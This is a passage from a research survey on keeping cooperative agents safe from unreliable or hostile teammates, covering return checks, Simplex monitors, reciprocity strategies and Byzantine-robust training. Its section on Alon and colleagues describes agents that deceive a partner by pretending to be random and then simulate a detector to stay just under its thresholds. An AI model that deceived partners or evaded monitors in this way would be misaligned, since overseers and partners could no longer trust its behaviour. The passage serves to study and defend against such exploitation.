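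Powers and colleagues later concluded more generally that two algorithms that both meet the safety requirement can never be the best choice against each other in Chicken. If a player knows that its partner has to secure the minimum against anyone, it does best by always daring, so either designer could do better by switching to that strategy. The guarantee limits how much a partner can take from the agent, but it also lets the partner predict how far it can push.

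### Why a good model does not replace the check

CMLeS, which learns to respond to players with limited memory, also turned out to need a return check. *Convergence, Targeted Optimality, and Safety in Multiagent Learning* (Chakraborty and Stone, 2010) uses K for the number of recent rounds that such a player takes into account. The agent knows only an upper limit on K.

CMLeS first tests whether the other players are also running CMLeS. It plays an equilibrium that all copies would compute and checks whether the others play it too. If they don't, it builds a model of them for each possible memory length, recording how often they took each action after each recent history of that length. It then picks the shortest memory length beyond which longer ones don't meaningfully change the predictions, and learns a best response to that model.

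This works well on players of the expected kind. Chakraborty and Stone used a three-player version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game where each player gains by defecting although all would do better if everyone cooperated. The other two players defected if CMLeS had defected in any of the last five rounds. Given an upper limit of ten on the memory length, CMLeS found the right length in about 2,000 rounds and was playing almost optimally by round 16,000.

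After publication, Chakraborty and Stone found a flaw in the safety guarantee through discussions with colleagues, and they describe it in a note at the front of a corrected version. A player outside the target class might still look like one with a short memory. The algorithm could then settle on a short-memory model of that player, keep playing a best response to it, and earn less than the security value indefinitely.

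Their correction is a return check, in which the algorithm periodically compares its average return with the security value minus ε. If the average is lower, it plays its maximin strategy until it has made up the loss, which can take a long time. In the joint-or-solo game, an agent that averaged 2 over 100 rounds would have to work alone for 300 rounds to bring its average up to 3.5.

Testing the teammate's type cannot replace checking the agent's own reward. A check on the agent's return catches a saboteur who passes an attendance test but ruins the work. But it does not detect a teammate who cuts the value of the joint task from 10 to 5, because the agent still gets more than its minimum. Detecting that harm requires a model of how much reward the task should give.

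Chakraborty and Stone left out their safety experiments for lack of space, but Crandall and Goodrich (2011), in *Learning to compete, coordinate, and cooperate in repeated games using reinforcement learning*, ran a comparable test on their M-Qubed algorithm. M-Qubed learns how much each action tends to earn after each recent history. It also tracks its accumulated loss, or how far its total reward has fallen short of what the maximin strategy would have earned. It uses a cautious rule with probability (loss ÷ limit)¹⁰, where the designer sets the limit. That probability is about 0.1% at half the limit and 35% at nine tenths of it. If the loss ever reaches the limit, M-Qubed plays maximin for the rest of the game.

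Crandall and Goodrich tested M-Qubed at rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that knew its current strategy exactly, with payoffs of 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. M-Qubed earned almost nothing at first, but its average reached the security value of 0.5 after about 3,500 rounds. A version without the loss record played maximin only when its own estimates showed that nothing else would earn more. Those estimates were sometimes too high, and the opponent exploited each error, so this version stayed below the security value throughout. An agent that has misjudged its partner has probably also misjudged its future rewards, so the trigger for a fallback should use the rewards it has actually received.

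### When the fallback may no longer be available

In the joint-or-solo game, the agent can work alone in any round and get the same 4 points. In many tasks that option can disappear, because each action changes the situation the agent faces next. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a wingman who must stay at least 30 metres from the lead aircraft. A wingman just outside that distance may be closing too fast to turn, climb or descend in time. They therefore distinguish the constraint set, the states that currently break no rule, from the safe set, the states from which a given controller can keep obeying the rules.

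A return check works poorly in such tasks because it uses only past rewards, and the wingman's record is perfect until the collision. The return the agent can guarantee itself depends on its current state, so it has to check whether its fallback would still work from the state its next action leads to.

Engineers have used a design of this kind for decades. The Simplex architecture pairs a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify with a simple, verified one. A monitor switches to the simple controller when necessary. Crenshaw (2008), in a doctoral dissertation, traces the idea to a 2001 paper by Lui Sha and describes it as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

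Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, starts with a simpler case, a sorting program with one routine that is fast but unverified and another that is slow but proven correct. The system lets the fast routine rearrange the list, checks that the result is in order, and uses the slow routine if the answer is wrong or late. Sha notes that the design would be just as safe if a person did the sorting. An agent can do the same with a teammate whose work is easy to check. It doesn't need to judge whether the teammate is honest, because it can discard a bad answer and lose only time.

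This kind of check doesn't work for most actions in the physical world, because it is often impossible to tell whether an action such as a steering command is correct. Sha's monitor instead checks a command's consequences, and allows it only if the simple controller could still recover from the resulting state. The Boeing 777, for example, has a sophisticated flight controller and a secondary one based on the 747's, which had been in use for more than 25 years. The aircraft should always fly within the limits that the secondary controller can handle.

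*Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) gives the example of a rover with a simple braking controller, which can prevent a collision if it takes over while the braking distance is still shorter than the distance to the nearest obstacle. At 2 metres per second, with braking at 1 metre per second squared, the rover needs 2 metres to stop. If it travels at a constant speed and the monitor runs ten times a second, the rover covers another 0.2 metres between checks, so the monitor has to act when an obstacle is 2.2 metres away.

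The monitor doesn't have to identify the cause of a failure. Hobbs and colleagues describe an F-16 student pilot who lost consciousness during a hard turn in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted at the student to recover. An automatic system then detected that a crash was imminent, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. It would have done the same if the pilot had been distracted or had dived on purpose.

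Simplex was designed for a controller that might fail, whereas an agent in a team worries about someone else. Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, moved it closer to that problem by giving every robot in a team its own monitor and fallback. For each safety rule, such as keeping two robots apart, a function h measures how far the current state is from the edge of the recoverable region. It is positive inside the region and zero at the edge. The monitor calculates λ, the most that h could fall before the next check if the robots took the worst possible actions. The switches work as follows:

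- If h is less than λ for any rule, the robot changes to its fallback, which takes the action that moves it away from danger fastest.
- If h is greater than mλ for every rule, with m above 1, the robot returns to its normal controller. The gap between the two thresholds stops it from switching back and forth.

The monitor allows for the worst a neighbour could do before the next check, but the fallback depends on the neighbour doing its share, which is a serious weakness when the neighbour is distrusted. Keeping two robots apart constrains their combined actions. The robots can't negotiate at every step, so Mehmood and colleagues split the constraint and make each robot responsible for half. Their proof of safety therefore requires every robot to run the same architecture.

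A Byzantine teammate, meaning one that may act arbitrarily because of a fault or an attack, would not do its share, so an agent recovering from it would have to meet the whole condition alone. This shrinks the recoverable region and forces the agent to switch earlier. If the teammate is faster and determined to collide, there may be no recoverable state left. A stand-alone mode therefore has to work without the teammate's cooperation as well as without its messages.

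Switching earlier means spending more time in the cautious mode. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) reduces this time by using several verified fallbacks. The complex controller may act as long as at least one fallback could recover from the result, so it stays in control in more situations. Otherwise, the monitor picks the suitable fallback that recovers fastest. It can switch to another fallback during the recovery, and it returns control to the complex controller afterwards.

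A Simplex monitor enforces only the rules its designer wrote down. A teammate who wastes the agent's time without pushing it towards the edge of the recoverable region would never trigger the monitor, so the agent would still need a return check to monitor its reward.

### Asking for evidence before cooperating

A return check and a Simplex monitor both let the agent cooperate until something goes wrong. The agent could instead start with the safe policy and adopt a cooperative one only when the evidence for it is strong enough. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) does this for an agent with a large set of recorded episodes and a list of candidate policies. It builds on Seldonian optimisation, a 2019 framework in which an algorithm returns a solution only if the data show, with a chosen level of confidence, that the solution avoids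 some undesirable behaviour.

For each candidate, the method estimates a score g, such as the average reward or how often the agents agree. It cannot run the candidate, so it uses episodes from other policies. One option is to give more weight to episodes in which the agent acted as the candidate would have, but these weights make the estimate very noisy. Zorzi and colleagues therefore predict the score with a model of the task and the teammates' types, and use the weighted episodes to correct the model's errors.

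Zorzi and colleagues then calculate a lower bound that each candidate's true score exceeds with high probability. Among the candidates whose bound is above a threshold d, the method returns the one with the highest estimated reward. If there are none, it returns "No Solution". They chose d by hand in their experiments. They also mention a related method by Satija and colleagues (2021), which requires a new policy to do at least as well as the one that collected the data. If d is the security value and g is the average reward, the agent can use the method as a form of return check before it relies on anyone.

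The joint-or-solo game shows how much evidence this takes. Suppose the agent requires 95% confidence that the joint task's average payoff is above 4, and uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an observed average can be from the true one. Nine appearances in 10 rounds are enough. A teammate who turns up 60% of the time needs about 40 rounds to meet this standard, and one who turns up half the time needs about 150. All three are worth cooperating with, but the agent works alone longest when paired with the teammate who would help least, so the delay does less harm than it might seem.

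Zorzi and colleagues tested the method in three environments and compared it with simply choosing the candidate that had the highest estimated reward:

- In a coordination game with three agents and ten states, the simple approach chose a policy below the threshold 10% to 25% of the time. The new method never did. With 20 recorded episodes, it found an acceptable policy about a quarter of the time.
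- In a two-player version of blackjack, the method needed at least 5,000 episodes before it began to choose policies. With very small datasets and the less strict of two statistical bounds, it occasionally chose a bad one.
- In level-based foraging, where the score was the reward itself, it found an acceptable policy about 75% of the time with 10,000 episodes. With 5,000 or more, the simple approach stopped making mistakes too.

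The method uses types more safely than CMLeS originally did. If the teammate model is wrong, the estimates become noisier but not biased, so the agent needs more data but is no more likely to adopt a bad policy. This protection requires teammates to behave the same way during deployment as in the recordings, and to make choices that do not depend on the agent's. A hostile teammate could behave well until the agent has seen enough data. The method also has no fallback of its own, because "No Solution" rules out options without specifying an alternative.

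### When the guaranteed minimum is worth very little

Critics of this view object that worst-case play is too cautious to be useful, especially when a task needs two agents. Crandall and Goodrich accept that an agent can easily secure its minimum by always playing maximin, but they consider this "typically undesirable" because the agent can usually do much better. In the stag hunt, one of their test games, two players who cooperate get 1 each, while an agent that refuses to rely on the other player can guarantee itself 0.5. In another, the Offset Game, a player scores only when the other allows it. The players can average 0.5 by taking turns, but neither can guarantee itself more than 0.

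In the tournament run by Powers and colleagues, the pure maximin strategy scored much lower than their own algorithm. When two copies of the same algorithm played each other, maximin averaged 0.103 and their algorithm averaged 0.496. With four players, the averages were 0.023 and 0.559. This is a good argument against using maximin all the time, but not against keeping it as a fallback, since their algorithm also uses maximin against players who do not cooperate.

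A harder case is a task where the agent can achieve nothing alone, such as lifting an item that needs two robots. If the reward can't go below zero, the security value is zero, and a return check can't detect a shortfall. The agent also has no reason to fall back, because it earns nothing by working alone. It might as well keep trying with the teammate unless it has something else to do.

A fallback is more useful when a failed attempt does damage. Suppose two robots get 10 points for moving a beam, and lose 30 if one of them lets go. Leaving the beam where it is scores zero, which is better on average than trying unless the teammate holds on more than three times out of four. A fallback's value depends on how much worse betrayal would be, so a policy that achieves nothing can still be the right one. Fallbacks often do achieve something, though. For example, a car that stops trusting radio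 messages from the vehicle ahead can use its own sensors to keep following at a greater distance.

The agent can sometimes raise its minimum by distrusting only the teammate it has doubts about. The algorithm that Powers and colleagues use for larger groups separates players with steady habits from players who do not cooperate, then calculates the maximin strategy, taking the steady players' behaviour as given. Suppose a third worker in the joint-or-solo game turns up 80% of the time and can stand in for the distrusted teammate. The joint task then pays at least 8 points a round on average, even if the distrusted teammate never comes, so the minimum doubles. The new guarantee is weaker in that it fails if the third worker's behaviour also changes.

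The fallback can also adapt to the opponent. Powers and colleagues replaced their maximin strategy with GIGA, a learning algorithm that guarantees the same minimum but can also exploit an opponent's mistakes. The change brought moderate gains and rarely did harm.

Switching to a safe policy does the most harm when the agent can't switch back. M-Qubed switches permanently to maximin once its losses reach a limit, and Crandall and Goodrich acknowledge that a run of unlucky exploration can lock it into maximin when another strategy would score higher. In the joint-or-solo game, with a limit of 20 points, an agent using this rule would permanently abandon about 3% of teammates who turn up 60% of the time, although they are worth 6 points a round. A higher limit makes this rarer but lets a hostile teammate cause larger losses before the agent switches.

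Powers and Shoham's rule avoids the problem by trying again, so a hostile teammate gets repeated chances. Neither rule gives that teammate a reason to behave better unless it also loses something when the agent stops cooperating.

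## Third view: withdraw cooperation to discourage exploitation

A fallback can also affect the teammate. The joint-or-solo game has so far given only the agent's rewards, so suppose the teammate also earns 10 when both do the joint task. If the teammate stays away when the agent comes to do it, the teammate can sell the materials the agent has brought and earn 12. When the agent works alone, there is nothing to sell, and the teammate earns 4 on its own.

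| What happens in the round | Agent | Teammate | Team total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both do the joint task | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| The agent picks the joint task and the teammate stays away | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| The agent works alone | 4 | 4 | 8 |

A selfish teammate, one that only wants to earn as much as it can, will always stay away if the agent always picks the joint task. But if the agent responds to each absence by working alone for one round, the teammate gains 2 by staying away and then loses 6, so it does better by turning up. Researchers who take this view choose when to fall back, and for how long, to discourage absences.

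This kind of fallback can only deter a teammate who knows about it. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) studies players who can inspect each other's strategies. Players who share only with others who share deter defectors, but each player who shares unconditionally increases the amount a defector could take. When there are no defectors, both kinds of sharer earn the same, so players gain nothing by keeping the condition. A designer whose agents have never encountered a defector might drop the fallback for the same reason.

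Withdrawal should also be proportionate, because the agent loses 6 too in each round it withdraws if the teammate would have turned up. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) scales punishment to the severity of the defection, partly because constant punishment can hurt the punisher.

Finally, the withdrawal should be reversible, since a teammate who can never regain the agent's cooperation has nothing left to lose. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) describes a test in which two players each choose a quantity. Together they would earn most at 3.75 each, but self-interest pushes both towards 5. When the experimenters made one player jump to 5.625, the other, a language model, went up to 5. When the first dropped to 2.5 in the next round, the language model returned to 3.75. In the last round, an agent played its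 own best response because there was no future cooperation to protect. A threat to withdraw therefore becomes less effective as the partnership nears its end.

### Measuring what the partner gained

The classic strategy of this kind is tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the partner's last move. It needs each move to be clearly cooperative or not, but in most tasks cooperation takes a long series of actions that can't be classified individually in this way. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) adapts tit-for-tat to such tasks. Its agent can practise the task beforehand but plays only one game with its partner, so it has to do all its switching within that game.

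The agent prepares by training twice in self-play, that is, against a copy of itself. Training each copy to maximise its own reward produces a defecting policy, and training each to maximise the sum of both rewards produces a cooperative one. Defecting can mean withdrawing from the partner rather than attacking it. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's example of trade, the safe policy is to stop dealing with the partner, which would be a stand-alone mode.

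During the game, the agent works as follows:

1. It starts with the cooperative policy.
2. After each of the partner's actions, it calculates how much the partner gained by not cooperating. This debit is D = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′), where s is the situation, a is what the partner did and a′ is what the cooperative policy would have done. Q is the total reward the partner could expect if it took that action and both players cooperated from then on. If a and a′ are the same, the debit is zero. Otherwise, the agent simulates many copies of the game, half starting with a and half with a′, and compares the partner's average reward.
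3. It adds up the debits. Once the sum passes a threshold T, it uses more simulations to find a number of turns, k, for which defecting would cost the partner more than α times the debit, with α greater than 1.
4. It plays the defecting policy for k turns, resets the sum to zero and cooperates again, whatever the partner did in the meantime.

Ordinary tit-for-tat would wait for the partner to cooperate before cooperating again. Returning to cooperation automatically prevents two such agents from getting stuck in mutual defection, but, like Powers and Shoham's return check, it gives a determined defector repeated chances to exploit the agent.

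In the joint-or-solo game, the debit for staying away is 2, and the teammate loses 6 in each round of withdrawal. The agent therefore withdraws for one round when α is 2 and for two rounds when α is 4. A higher α makes cheating less attractive but increases the loss from a false fallback. A higher T makes false fallbacks rarer but lets the teammate cheat a little without consequences.

Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that a partner who knows exactly how the agent works does best by cooperating whenever the agent does, provided that the partner would lose enough from permanent mutual defection. In every situation, that loss must exceed d\*/δ, where d\* is the most the partner could gain from a single uncooperative action and δ is how much it values the next turn relative to this one. The joint-or-solo game meets this condition if the teammate values the next round at more than a quarter of the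 current one. The proof assumes that the agent's estimates are exact, that the partner can't do better during a withdrawal than by defecting too, and that all cooperative policies are compatible, so the players never have to agree on how to cooperate.

### The Coins and Pong experiments

In Coins, two players move around a 5 × 5 grid and get 1 point for any coin they pick up. If a player takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses 2 points. The players do best overall if each takes only its own colour. Selfish training produced agents that took every coin, while cooperative training produced agents that left the other's coins alone. Lerer and Peysakhovich played the strategies against each other for 1,000 games per pairing. The table shows the average rewards.

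| Agent's strategy | Agent, with a defector | Agent, with a copy of itself | Partner, if it cooperates | Partner, if it defects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always cooperate | −56 | 68 | 68 | 109 |
| Always defect | 2 | 2 | −56 | 2 |
| Switch and return | −14 | 63 | 65 | 32 |
| Defect forever after any deviation | 2 | 2 | −56 | 3 |

A partner earns 41 points more by defecting when it faces an agent that always cooperates, but 33 points more by cooperating when it faces the switching agent. Two switching agents also do nearly as well together as two agents that always cooperate.

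The last strategy failed because it treated any difference from its own cooperative policy as a betrayal. If an honest partner took another route to the same coin, the agent defected and never cooperated again. Its results are almost identical to those of an agent that always defects. The switching agent avoids this by measuring what the partner gained, since a different route to the same outcome gives the partner no gain.

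Because the switching agent offers to cooperate again after withdrawing, it earned 16 points less against a defector than it would have by always defecting. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest raising α after every withdrawal to limit this loss, but they did not test this.

The second game is a version of the video game Pong in which scoring a point gives 1 to the scorer and −2 to the other player, so the players' combined score is highest when nobody scores. The switching agent limited its losses to a defector, but the evidence that it deterred defection is weaker than in the first game. The paper's summary puts the benefit of cooperating with the switching agent at 2.5 points, while the full results give its partner −4 whether it cooperated or defected.

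Lerer and Peysakhovich also tested whether a partner would learn to cooperate. They fixed one player's strategy in Coins and trained a new, selfish agent against it. The new agent learned to exploit a pure cooperator, but it learned to cooperate with the switching agent, and both players earned more. This is better evidence for the view than the first set of games, in which each partner's strategy was fixed. However, the learner had many games to discover the consequences of cheating. A stranger who meets the agent once, without knowing its rule, has no such opportunity, so the fallback would protect the agent without deterring the stranger. They could not repeat the test in Pong because their training method was unstable under the settings the test required.

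### Matching the partner's degree of cooperation

The switching agent either cooperates or defects. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, made the response gradual. They trained one cooperative and one defecting policy, then blended them:

π(w) = w × π(cooperative) + (1 − w) × π(defecting)

The weight w, between 0 and 1, is the policy's cooperation degree. Blending requires training only the two original policies. The degrees only rank policies, so a policy with w = 0.6 is more cooperative than one with w = 0.3, but not necessarily twice as cooperative.

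Wang and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate the partner's degree of cooperation from a sequence of observations. They used only examples of full cooperation and full defection, but the network's output rose almost linearly when they tested it on blends of the two. During play, the agent smooths these estimates over time and sets its own degree of cooperation slightly higher than its estimate of the partner's.

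The small addition gets two suspicious agents out of mutual defection. With an addition of 0.1 and perfect estimates, two agents that both started at zero would reach full cooperation after ten adjustments, while an agent facing a permanent defector would stay at 0.1. In Wang and colleagues' two test games, pairs of these agents reached full cooperation from every combination of starting policies, including when both began by defecting. Cooperation took longer in the game where defecting meant firing a beam that temporarily removed the other player, because both agents had to stop firing before either looked cooperative.

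Wang and colleagues also tested the agent with a partner that alternated between full cooperation and full defection. The agent earned more than it would have by always cooperating, and the pair earned more in total than if the agent had always defected. They don't claim that the agent earned more than it would have by always defecting. The partner alternated on a fixed schedule, whatever the agent did, so the test could show whether the agent protected itself but not whether it deterred defection. When the partner changed quickly, the network became less accurate, and by the time the agent had adjusted, the partner could have changed again.

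### Using only the agent's own reward

Both methods need to know the partner's rewards, at least during training. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. The agent learns to predict how its partner will respond to each of its actions. It estimates how good an outcome is for the partner by applying its own reward estimates as if it were in the partner's position. Adding this estimate to the agent's own value gives a cooperative policy, and subtracting it gives an adversarial one.

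After each step, the agent subtracts the value it got from the value it would have expected with a cooperative partner, and adds the difference to a running total that can't fall below zero. When the total passes a threshold, the agent plays the adversarial policy for a fixed number of steps, then resets the total and cooperates again.

Morri and colleagues tested an agent that switches between a cooperative policy and a fallback policy by pairing it with a selfish agent that was learning with PPO. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where two cooperators earn 3 each, a version that always cooperated earned 0.7 while the PPO learner earned 3.7. When the agent could switch, the pair earned a combined 5.99 out of a possible 6, compared with 2 for a pair of PPO agents. The result was just as good when the agent learned both its policies during the same games instead of beforehand.

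The switch was less useful in CleanUp-Lite, where the main difficulty was coordination. Players earn points by picking apples, which stop growing unless somebody cleans a river for no reward. The pair earned 18 points on average when the agent always cooperated, 16 when it switched and 14 when two PPO agents played. The results varied enough between runs that the order is tentative, but it makes sense, because punishing a partner who doesn't know how to divide the work won't teach them to do it.

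Morri and colleagues considered only two players because any defection must then come from the one partner, and the punishment can target that partner. In a larger team, an agent that stops doing its share of a joint task also hurts teammates who did nothing wrong.

### When the partner is cleverer than the agent's models

All of this assumes that the agent can recognise exploitation, but a partner who can predict the agent's reasoning may be able to hide it. Alon, Barnby and colleagues study this problem in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (2024), published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2026 as *ℵ-IPOMDP*. In an interactive partially observable Markov decision process (IPOMDP), agents hold beliefs about each other, including about each other's beliefs, but only to a limited depth. An agent that can't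 reason about what others believe about it has no model of a partner who can, so no amount of Bayesian updating will lead it to the right answer.

The main example is a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender receives 1 unit of money and offers part of it to a receiver. If the receiver accepts, they split the money that way, and if it refuses, both get nothing. The receiver believes that the sender is either random or one of two types that try to keep as much as they can. The receiver gains by refusing low offers from those two types, because they then offer more. Refusing a random sender's offers achieves nothing, so the receiver should accept any offer from it.

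A cleverer sender can exploit this by pretending to be random. It opens with a high offer, which the two greedy types would almost never make, so the receiver concludes that the sender is random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply. Because a random sender is equally likely to make any offer, the low ones don't count against that belief. The sender kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected, and the receiver never changed its behaviour.

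Alon and colleagues' solution, which they name after the Hebrew letter aleph (ℵ), doesn't require the receiver to understand the trick. The agent puts every type it knows through two tests:

- **Typical behaviour.** The agent checks whether the type would have produced a sequence of actions like this one. If each action is independent of the rest, it compares how often each has occurred with how often the type would choose it. Otherwise, it simulates many sequences from the type, compresses them with the file-compression program gzip and compares how much they shrink. A sender who repeats the same low offer produces a sequence that shrinks too much to be random.
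- **Expected reward.** The agent simulates how much it would have earned in total with this type, and checks whether its actual total falls within the usual range.

For the rest of the game, the agent rules out any type that fails either test. When no types remain, it concludes that none of its models fit the other player and switches to an out-of-belief policy, which ignores its beliefs about that player. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, this is the maximin policy. In a game where both can gain, it is a grim trigger, refusing to cooperate for the rest of the game.

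The refusal hurts the receiver too, which makes it a credible threat. A return check would be useless here because the receiver's security value is zero. But a sender who can predict the refusal has a reason to avoid triggering it. In the simulations, the clever senders still pretended to be random, but they had to vary their offers and keep the receiver's total high enough to pass the tests. With one choice of settings, the ratio of the sender's total reward to the receiver's fell by more than 40%.

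A fairer split didn't always mean the receiver earned more. Against one type of deceptive sender, some detector settings barely reduced the receiver's reward compared with having no detector, while others cut it by more than half. Alon and colleagues describe the results as "more equitable (if potentially less lucrative)". The best settings also differed between senders.

In the zero-sum game, a row player and a column player each choose a line of a payoff table. There are two possible tables, and only the row player may know which is in use. The players don't see their rewards until the end. A row player who reasons one level deeper than its opponent can act as though the other table were in use. This misleads the column player into its worst choices and opens an average gap of 7 points between them. A column player who reasons one level deeper than that row player recognises the bluff and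 takes 2 points a round from it. When Alon and colleagues gave the row player their detector, it noticed its opponent's unusual behaviour and switched to the maximin policy. The column player could then earn at most zero, and both players ended with nothing.

### Over-suspicion and planning around the detector

Alon and colleagues warn that the detector can raise false alarms. With strict settings, it misclassified random senders as non-random, and the receiver refused offers it should have accepted. A slight error in the agent's model or an innocent mistake by the partner might also make the partner look unusual. Since the agent can't readmit a type or end a grim trigger, the effects of a false alarm last until the end of the game. Alon and colleagues compare this excessive suspicion to paranoia, and suggest replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a measure of how well the behaviour fits each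 type. Their detector also reacts when the agent earns more than expected, although a designer can turn this off.

They also point out that a cleverer partner can simulate the detector to predict when it will fire, then stay just inside its limits. This happened in their own experiments, where the senders responded to the detector by finding a new form of deception. The detector still helps because a sender has to give up part of its gains to remain undetected. They also mention a partner who treats the agent generously until the end and then betrays it, when the fallback comes too late to matter.

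### A partner who wants the team to fail

Threatening to withdraw works only if the partner would rather cooperate than be left alone. A selfish teammate would, since it earns 10 a round when both cooperate and 4 when the agent withdraws. A saboteur who wants the team to earn as little as possible would most like the agent to withdraw. The team then earns 8, compared with 12 when the teammate takes the materials and 20 when both cooperate (last column of the table).

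A longer withdrawal makes this worse. If the agent works alone for one round after each absence, a selfish teammate who stays away once loses 4 overall, while a saboteur who does the same makes the team lose 20. If the agent works alone for five rounds, the selfish teammate loses 28 and the saboteur makes the team lose 68. A saboteur could therefore stay away occasionally just to provoke the agent into withdrawing.

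Lerer and Peysakhovich's results in Coins show the same pattern. A defector and a pure cooperator earned 53 points between them, while a defector and the switching agent earned 18. Switching raised the agent's score by 42 points but lowered the defector's by 77. A saboteur, unlike a selfish defector, would welcome that loss. The grim trigger in the ultimatum game is even easier to abuse. A sender who only wanted the receiver to earn nothing could make a few suspicious offers, and the receiver would then refuse all later ones.

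The agent should still withdraw from a saboteur, because 4 is better than 0, but it then does so for protection, which changes how the switch should work, starting with the trigger. Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent adds up what its partner has gained, so a saboteur who stays away without selling the materials would never set it off. The saboteur gives up 10 points each time, which the formula counts as a negative debit, and it could even use this credit to cheat later. Morri and colleagues' agent would detect the sabotage because it counts its own losses.

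The best length of withdrawal also depends on the teammate. One round is enough to deter a selfish teammate, but with withdrawals that short, a saboteur who stays away whenever the agent tries the joint task would waste every other round, leaving the agent with an average of 2. To average close to 4, the agent has to withdraw for much longer. It usually can't tell in advance which kind of teammate it has, but it can learn something from the response, since a selfish teammate who understands the threat should cooperate after the first withdrawal or two and a saboteur won't.

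An agent could therefore start with short withdrawals and make them longer each time. If it withdrew for one round after the first absence and doubled the length after each later one, a saboteur could waste only 10 of the first 1,000 rounds, compared with 500 if every withdrawal lasted one round. However, accidental absences would trigger the same doubling. With a reliable teammate who missed one round in ten by accident, the agent would spend only about 100 of those 1,000 rounds on the joint task.

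## Fourth view: train one policy that carries the doubt and never switches

An agent that falls back at a threshold reacts late and abruptly, because it relies on its teammate completely until its belief or average reward crosses the threshold, and then not at all. Researchers who take the fourth view want doubt to affect every action, so they train one policy in advance and the agent follows it with every teammate.

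With only two tasks to choose from, this makes no difference. In the joint-or-solo game, the best single policy would still change from one task to the other at a belief of 2/7. It does make a difference when there is an option in between. Suppose the agent can also do the joint task in a guarded way, holding back some materials so that it can finish a small part alone.

| Task | Teammate turns up | Teammate stays away | Average with reliable type | Average with hostile type |
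| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint | 10 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| Guarded joint | 8 | 2 | 7.4 | 3.2 |
| Solo | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The guarded task is the best choice whenever the agent's belief that its teammate is reliable lies between 0.19 and 0.43. At a belief of 2/7, it is worth 4.4 points, while the joint and solo tasks are each worth 4. A library with one best response per type would not contain it, because it is not the best response to either type. HBA would find it too, but HBA has to plan during the task, while training a policy does that planning beforehand.

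### Training with a hidden adversary

*Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023; published at ICLR 2024) applies this idea to Byzantine teammates. At the start of each game, each agent randomly receives a type, θ, which is 0 for a cooperative agent and 1 for an adversary. No agent knows the others' types. If an agent is an adversary, a hostile policy replaces all of its actions with ones meant to minimize the team's shared reward.

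Earlier approaches are extreme cases of this framework. Ordinary cooperative training assumes that every type is 0. M3DDPG, a robust training method from 2019, prepares each agent for small worst-case changes in all the other agents' actions, as if every type were 1. Li and colleagues consider this too conservative because an attacker is unlikely to control the whole team.

Their algorithm is called EIR-MAPPO. MAPPO is a version of PPO for teams, and the prefix stands for "ex interim robust", a term from game theory explained below. Training repeats these steps:

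1. Half the time there is no adversary. Otherwise, chance picks one agent to be the adversary.
2. The team plays the game. A belief network reads what each agent has observed so far and estimates which of the others is the adversary.
3. The trainer knows the true types, so it corrects the belief network by comparing its estimates with them.
4. The adversary's policy learns to lower the team's reward. The team's policy, which takes the belief as an input, learns to raise it.

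Li and colleagues update the adversary's policy more often than the team's, ten times per team update in the simplest of the three test games and five times in the other two. The team therefore always trains against an adversary that has largely adjusted to it. They prove that this kind of training converges under certain assumptions. They gave the adversary more updates rather than a much higher learning rate because higher rates could make its training unstable and needed extensive tuning.

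The networks don't change after training, but the agent still adapts because the belief network keeps processing new observations and passing new estimates to the policy. Li and colleagues use a network for this because applying Bayes' rule requires knowing how the other agents choose their actions, which an agent in deployment doesn't know.

### Planning on the prior or on the current belief

Game theorists call a decision ex ante if a player makes it before learning anything about the others, and ex interim if the player has learned something but not everything. Li and colleagues use the terms for two ways of planning against an adversary:

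Ex ante: max over π of E_{p(θ)} [ min over π̂ of V_θ(s) ]

Ex interim: max over π of E_{p(θ | H)} [ min over π̂ of V_θ(s) ]

Here π is the team's policy, π̂ is the adversary's, and V_θ(s) is the team's expected total reward from situation s if the types are θ. Both formulas assume that any adversary will try to minimize the team's reward, but they weight the possibility of an adversary differently. The ex ante planner uses its starting probabilities, p(θ), throughout the game. The ex interim planner uses p(θ | H), the probabilities given everything it has observed, H.

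The joint-or-solo game shows how much this helps. In the version with two tasks, suppose that half of all teammates are hostile and that a hostile teammate at worst turns up 20% of the time. The joint task then has an average reward of 5.5, so the ex ante agent chooses it in every round. The ex interim agent updates its belief after each round, and even in rounds when it works alone, it sees whether the teammate came. The table shows the average reward per round.

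| Agent | Reliable teammate | Hostile teammate | Average of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ex ante | 9 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Ex interim, first ten rounds | 8.9 | 3.6 | 6.3 |
| Ex interim, long run | 9 | 4 | 6.5 |

The ex ante agent can also be too cautious. If only 20% of teammates are reliable, the joint task is worth 3.4 points on average, so the agent works alone for 4 points a round even when its teammate has shown up fifty times in a row. The ex interim agent would eventually earn 9 points a round with that teammate.

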